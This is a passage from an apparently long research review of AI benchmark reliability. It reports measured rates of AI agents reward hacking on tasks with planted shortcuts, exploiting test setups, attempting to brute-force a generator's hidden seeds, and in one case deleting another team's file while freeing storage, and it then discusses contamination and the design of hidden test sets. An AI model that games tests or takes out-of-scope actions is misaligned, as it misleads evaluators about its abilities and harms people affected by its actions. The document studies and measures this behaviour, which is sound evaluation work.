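where x is the list of measurements, β is a set of weights that applies to every source, and b is a constant that differs between sources. The measurements carry no information about b. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate b from a source's known values. This raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set with new sources.

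The second task has near-copies of test records in the training data. The third has labels set by coin flips, so no method can reliably beat 50% without cheating.

Every repeat used newly generated data, but the shortcut was built into the generator. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies, and 16.3% on the coin flips. Half the runs included a warning against such shortcuts, but the warning reduced the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

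| Runs judged to be reward hacking (%) | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All seven agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Each agent's margin of error is 8 to 10 points, so DeepSeek's increase may be due to chance. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

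It is debatable whether all these runs deserve the label. Without the warning, the agents' task was only to optimise the public score, and using a source's past values is sensible if future records will come from the same sources. That defence is weaker for the runs with a warning. Most of the agents also seem to have recognised what they were doing. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned their own method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges flagged.

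Warnings can work better than this. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it increased cheating in four models. That warning listed the forbidden actions, which may be easier for a model to recognise than a misleading pattern in data.

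In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found much less cheating when they tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks. AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every case included in the count. Only 38 runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the test. The scoring code ran separately from the agents and used its own clean files, so no attempt to tamper with it raised a score. Eight of the 38 runs earned some credit, but removing that credit lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

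One of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to find a generator's private seeds by testing many possible values, but failed. With the right seed and a copy of the generator, an agent could recreate the hidden instances, much as a cheater could use the SMT Competition's scrambling seed. The risk depends on the seed's length. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer may be able to try one by one, while a 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

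Agents in OWE-Bench overfitted far more often than they cheated. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, gave a database program shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the agents' solutions averaged 18 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones. Part of this gap arose because some hidden cases deliberately tested different conditions. On five of the nine tasks that drew visible and hidden cases in the same way, the gap was at most 3.1 points.

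The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much cheating varies between models. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the two Gemini models.

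Rates from different studies are hard to compare because their definitions differ. Gray Swan's measure covers more than gaming a score. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. The UK AI Security Institute counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action that serves the task's goal. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

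How often models exploit a benchmark also depends on how much opportunity it gives them. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task, whereas Cole and colleagues had agents attack each task before release and reviewed it for resistance to exploits. A low exploit rate on a well-protected benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well on a badly protected one.

### Tests that miss errors

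Weak tests can inflate a score even without any attempt to cheat. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write fixes for 449 software problems and tests for those fixes, without showing it the benchmark's own tests. Of the 229 fixes that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

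Ahmed and colleagues then let Claude revise the fixes that had failed the generated tests. After revision, 22 more fixes passed, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In one Django example, the revised fix displayed ordinary data correctly, which was all the generated test checked. It mishandled data that could not be converted to the required format, which the hidden tests covered.

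The 21.8% figure may overstate the problem, because OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions. The two models are also old, and newer ones may write better tests. But replacing the 449 problems with new ones would not remove this kind of error, since a model that overlooks unusual inputs will tend to overlook them in its new tests too.

Carefully prepared tests can have gaps too. GSO is a benchmark in which models make existing software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts on it were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. GSO's developers have since added a separate detector for such attempts.

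### Right answers from invalid shortcuts

When a benchmark checks only final answers, a model can get credit for a guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models reach correct answers in science and mathematics by replacing the essential reasoning with a shortcut. For example, a model may remember a plausible formula and check that it fits the facts in the question, without deriving it or ruling out alternatives.

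A panel of AI judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. Among answers that received credit, the share with flagged shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. If the true share of shortcuts were 20%, a panel with these error rates would flag about 26% of solutions (0.2 × 61% + 0.8 × 17%). It would underestimate the share only if the true share were above about 30%. The error rates must also vary with difficulty, since the panel flagged so few of the easy solutions.

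People can also disagree about what counts as an invalid shortcut. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tries nearby primes until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem called for a number-theoretic derivation. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so if the product matches, the answer must be correct.

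They also told three leading models to give a rigorous derivation or admit that they could not. On a set of hard problems, the strictest version of this instruction lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from answers that the panel would have flagged. However, the models also gave up on some problems they could have solved properly.

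New questions do little to prevent guessing if their answers have the same form as the old ones. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers may be easier to guess and check than formulas, but they have not shown that this caused the difference.

### Which faults call for new instances?

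New instances help when a system depends on particular questions or answers. Faults in the scoring code need their own repairs.

| Fault | Effect of new instances | Repair to the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the answers | Removes the advantage if the answers change | None needed |
| The agent can find the answers during the test | Helps only if the new answers are out of reach | Store the answers outside the agent's environment |
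| The agent can alter the scorer or its results | None | Run the scorer separately |
| The tests miss errors | None if the new tests have the same gaps | Test more kinds of cases |
| The answers are easy to guess | None if the new answers have the same form | Check the reasoning, or ask for answers that are harder to guess |
| The generated data contain a shortcut | None if the generator repeats it | Score on separate data without the shortcut |

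Some benchmarks need both new tasks and repaired scoring code. New tasks would stop models from using the leaked fixes in SWE-bench Verified, but the BenchJack exploit would probably still work because it did not depend on the tasks' content. Repairing only the scoring code would block the exploit, but models could still reproduce the fixes they had memorised.

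## What should a benchmark designer fix, randomise, hide and replace?

Even with sound scoring code, a benchmark designer has to decide which instances each system gets. Most suites combine several of the options below.

| Decision | Main benefit | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the instances | Scores from different years are comparable | Developers can train or tune on them |
| Randomise them | Irrelevant features average out | Scores vary with the draw |
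| Hide them | Developers cannot train on them directly | Outsiders have to trust the organisers |
| Replace them | Recent models have not seen them | Difficulty can drift |

### Fixed instances from a generator

A designer can use a generator once and then keep its output. Xu, Wang and Meng (2026) did this in *AlgoWorlds* for planning problems, such as assigning delivery jobs to vehicles at the lowest cost. An AI agent has to look up the costs and limits with tools before it commits to a plan. A deterministic program generated three instances for each of ten problem types at each of four difficulty levels, or 120 in total. Each instance appears with two different sets of tools, which makes 240 tasks. An exact algorithm finds the best plan, and a second, independently written solver checks it.

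Every model gets the same tasks, so none benefits from an easier draw. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found the optimal plan in 38.61% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 38.19%. These percentages match 278 and 275 successes in 720 runs, so a difference of three runs decides their order. The suite has only 120 separate problems, so each score could have a standard error of up to 4.4 points as an estimate of performance on new instances.

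ARC-AGI-2, a suite of grid puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how fixed instances help over time, which AlgoWorlds is too new to do. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the suite's private competition test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. That comparison would be much harder to interpret if the puzzles had changed.

Xu and colleagues have published their code, so later models may train on the tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items back and adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter a test out of their training data. The string works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

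### How many templates, and how many instances of each?

Randomisation suits features that should not matter, such as the location of an optimum or the names in a question. Real engineering problems are harder to randomise because they may have no formula to transform. Kononova and colleagues suggest grouping real problems with similar landscapes instead, but there are few to group. Only 15 of the 63 entries in a catalogue of optimisation test problems were inspired by real applications.

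Designers who can write templates have to divide their budget between new templates and new instances. Let σ_T² be the variance between templates in a model's chance of success, and σ_I² the average variance between instances of the same template. If the T templates are a random sample of the problems of interest and each has m instances, the variance formula from *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* becomes

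σ_T²/T + σ_I²/(Tm).

Adding templates shrinks both terms. Suppose σ_T² is 0.0775 and σ_I² is 0.05, which fits a model with 85% accuracy because the two add up to 0.85 × 0.15. The table shows three ways to divide 5,000 runs.

| Templates × instances | Template term | Instance term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 50 | 0.000775 | 0.00001 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 × 5 | 0.0000775 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
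| 5,000 × 1 | 0.0000155 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |

GSM-Symbolic used the first design. The others are more precise, but someone has to write and check the extra templates. If a template costs C times as much as a run, the most economical number of instances per template is

m = √(C·σ_I²/σ_T²).

With C = 1,000, this gives about 25 instances. But a designer only has to make a template once and can test many models with it. With 40 models, C is effectively 1,000/40 = 25, and the best number of instances is only four.

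If a claim concerns only the templates in the test, the template term disappears and all three designs have a standard error of 0.3 points. Many instances per template also help show how reliably a model solves a particular type of problem. A thousand templates by the same few writers may share habits of phrasing or method, in which case they contain less independent information than the formula assumes.

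### Hidden instances in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The foundation uses the semi-private games for its official leaderboard, which means sending them to AI companies' servers, and reserves the fully private games for its competition.

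Scores on the public games are weak evidence of general ability. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results for coding agents on the same 25 games, but warns that the models may have been trained on them.

Hiding instances doesn't protect a test if developers can make close imitations. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose private puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's number code for colours, which the prompt did not mention. This suggests that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show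 how much that data raised the model's score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. This makes targeted training harder, but it also makes a gap between public and hidden scores harder to interpret. The foundation has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Outsiders cannot play the semi-private games to find out which account is right.

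Under that policy, AI companies must agree not to retain the test data, and three outside academics review the methods but not each result. ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, which limits the feedback that could inflate scores through repeated testing. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but the published runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

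ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores because a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private set has leaked. But a single gap can have several causes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a solver that scored 76.11% on public puzzles and 72.9% on semi-private ones. Land attributes the difference to the ordinary drop in performance on new puzzles, a privacy setting that disabled some tools, and an unstable connection to OpenAI's models. Chance could also explain some of it.

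The hidden games did not stay difficult for long. The best official score at launch was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that these scores came from a leak. But once models score nearly 100% on both sets, the gap between the two scores disappears whether or not the hidden games have leaked, so it can no longer serve as a warning.

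### New competitions and reworded tasks

MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, replaces its questions with ones from new competitions and, for research-level questions, from recent papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models saturated the platform's original competitions within a year, and that only one of its original benchmarks is still actively maintained. The average score across all MathArena benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in the same period, even though the maintainers kept adding harder tasks.

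Competitions provide few questions. The 2026 AIME has 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and the USA Mathematical Olympiad has six. MathArena's maintainers therefore use their proof competitions to follow the field's overall progress, not to rank models. Their Apex set has 12 problems that every model they tested in August 2025 had failed. Those models started at zero by construction, so a correct answer on a second attempt could look like progress even if the models had not improved.

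The maintainers also don't run every model on every new test. They estimate missing results with item response theory, which places model ability and test difficulty on a common scale. In a simple version, a model with ability θ solves a share 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)) of a test with difficulty b. If model A scores 73% on last year's test and model B scores 50%, A is one unit ahead on this scale. If only A then takes this year's test and scores 50%, the estimate for B is 27%.

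This method can adjust for a harder test, but it can also carry old contamination into new results. If A would have scored only 60% last year without leaked answers, its real lead over B is about 0.4 units, and B's estimate should be 40%.

In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept existing tasks but had AI agents repair and reword them. The tasks ask a language model to write code that describes a digital circuit. Across six benchmark sets, there were 99 tasks that every tested model consistently failed, and engineers confirmed that 47 were faulty. For example, one test required the name "TopModule", which the task description did not mention. After the repairs, GPT-4o's scores changed by between −1.3 and +3.8 points. Searching only among tasks that every model fails will miss other faults, such as tests that accept wrong answers.

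Wang and colleagues also had agents write four new descriptions of each task without changing what the circuit should do. CodeV, a model trained specifically for such tasks, scored 9.6% lower on the new descriptions, while a Llama model scored up to 6.1% higher. The researchers treat passing the original but failing a rewrite as a sign of overfitting, though an unreliable model will sometimes do this by chance. The Llama model's improvement is also a reason not to compare scores on the reworded tasks directly with scores on the originals.

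Some automatic methods make tests harder on purpose. *ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write several replacements for each question and another model check them, then keeps the replacements on which a sample of models does worst. This helps find shared weaknesses, but it can also favour faulty questions, because a wrong answer key makes every good model fail. If 2% of replacements have a wrong key that the checker misses, a set of ten candidates has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and the method will often select it.

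### Do date splits reveal contamination?

Regularly updated tests seem to offer a simple check for contamination. If a model scores higher on questions published before its training data ended than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier questions. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labelled by release date, reported such a drop.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the drop depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. On average, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' cutoff dates. The confidence interval, 0.6 to 3.8 points, is probably too narrow because it treats the models as independent, although they answered the same questions.

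Fill-in-the-blank questions gave a different result. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs on abstracts from an earlier set of mathematics papers, but only 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from the new set. When Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs.

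To examine why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. This fits the idea that rewriting stops a model from recalling the source, though the sample is small.

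The absence of a drop is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results do less to weaken the inference that a drop indicates contamination. If rewriting older LiveCodeBench problems removes a model's advantage on them, memorised wording plausibly explains that advantage. But a drop can also occur because later questions are harder or ask about events the model could not know about.

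As with variant gaps, a control model can help separate these explanations. Suppose the control's training data ends in October 2023 and a newer model's ends in July 2024. If the newer model's lead is unusually large on questions from the months in between, a change in difficulty is less likely to be the cause. The extra lead could still come from useful knowledge in the newer data rather than from copied questions.

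### What to report

Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers also need to know the test conditions, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed.

Published numbers can change too. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found changes to five figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A dated list of corrections would let readers know which figure to use.

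A result from a templated benchmark could look like this, with invented numbers and standard errors after the ± signs:

> Model X solved 85.0 ± 0.9% of 5,000 variants, five from each of 1,000 templates, produced by generator version 1.3 with seeds 101–105. Scores on the five sets of instances ranged from 84.1% to 85.8%. The model solved 86.0 ± 1.1% of the original questions, a paired gap of 1.0 ± 0.8 points. Changing only the names made 2% of correct answers wrong and changed 2% of all answers from wrong to right.

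Others need both the seeds and the generator's version number to recreate the questions, because the same seed can produce different questions after the generator's code changes. Organisers can draw the seeds after the submission deadline and publish them after the test, but the questions generated from those seeds are then no longer hidden.

The range across the five sets shows how much the score depends on which names and numbers are drawn. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with new templates, so the standard error of 0.9 points must include differences between templates. The separate scores on originals and variants let readers judge the gap.

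For each invariance tested, a report should name the change and count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, since the two cancel out in the average. It should also list the changes that nobody tested.
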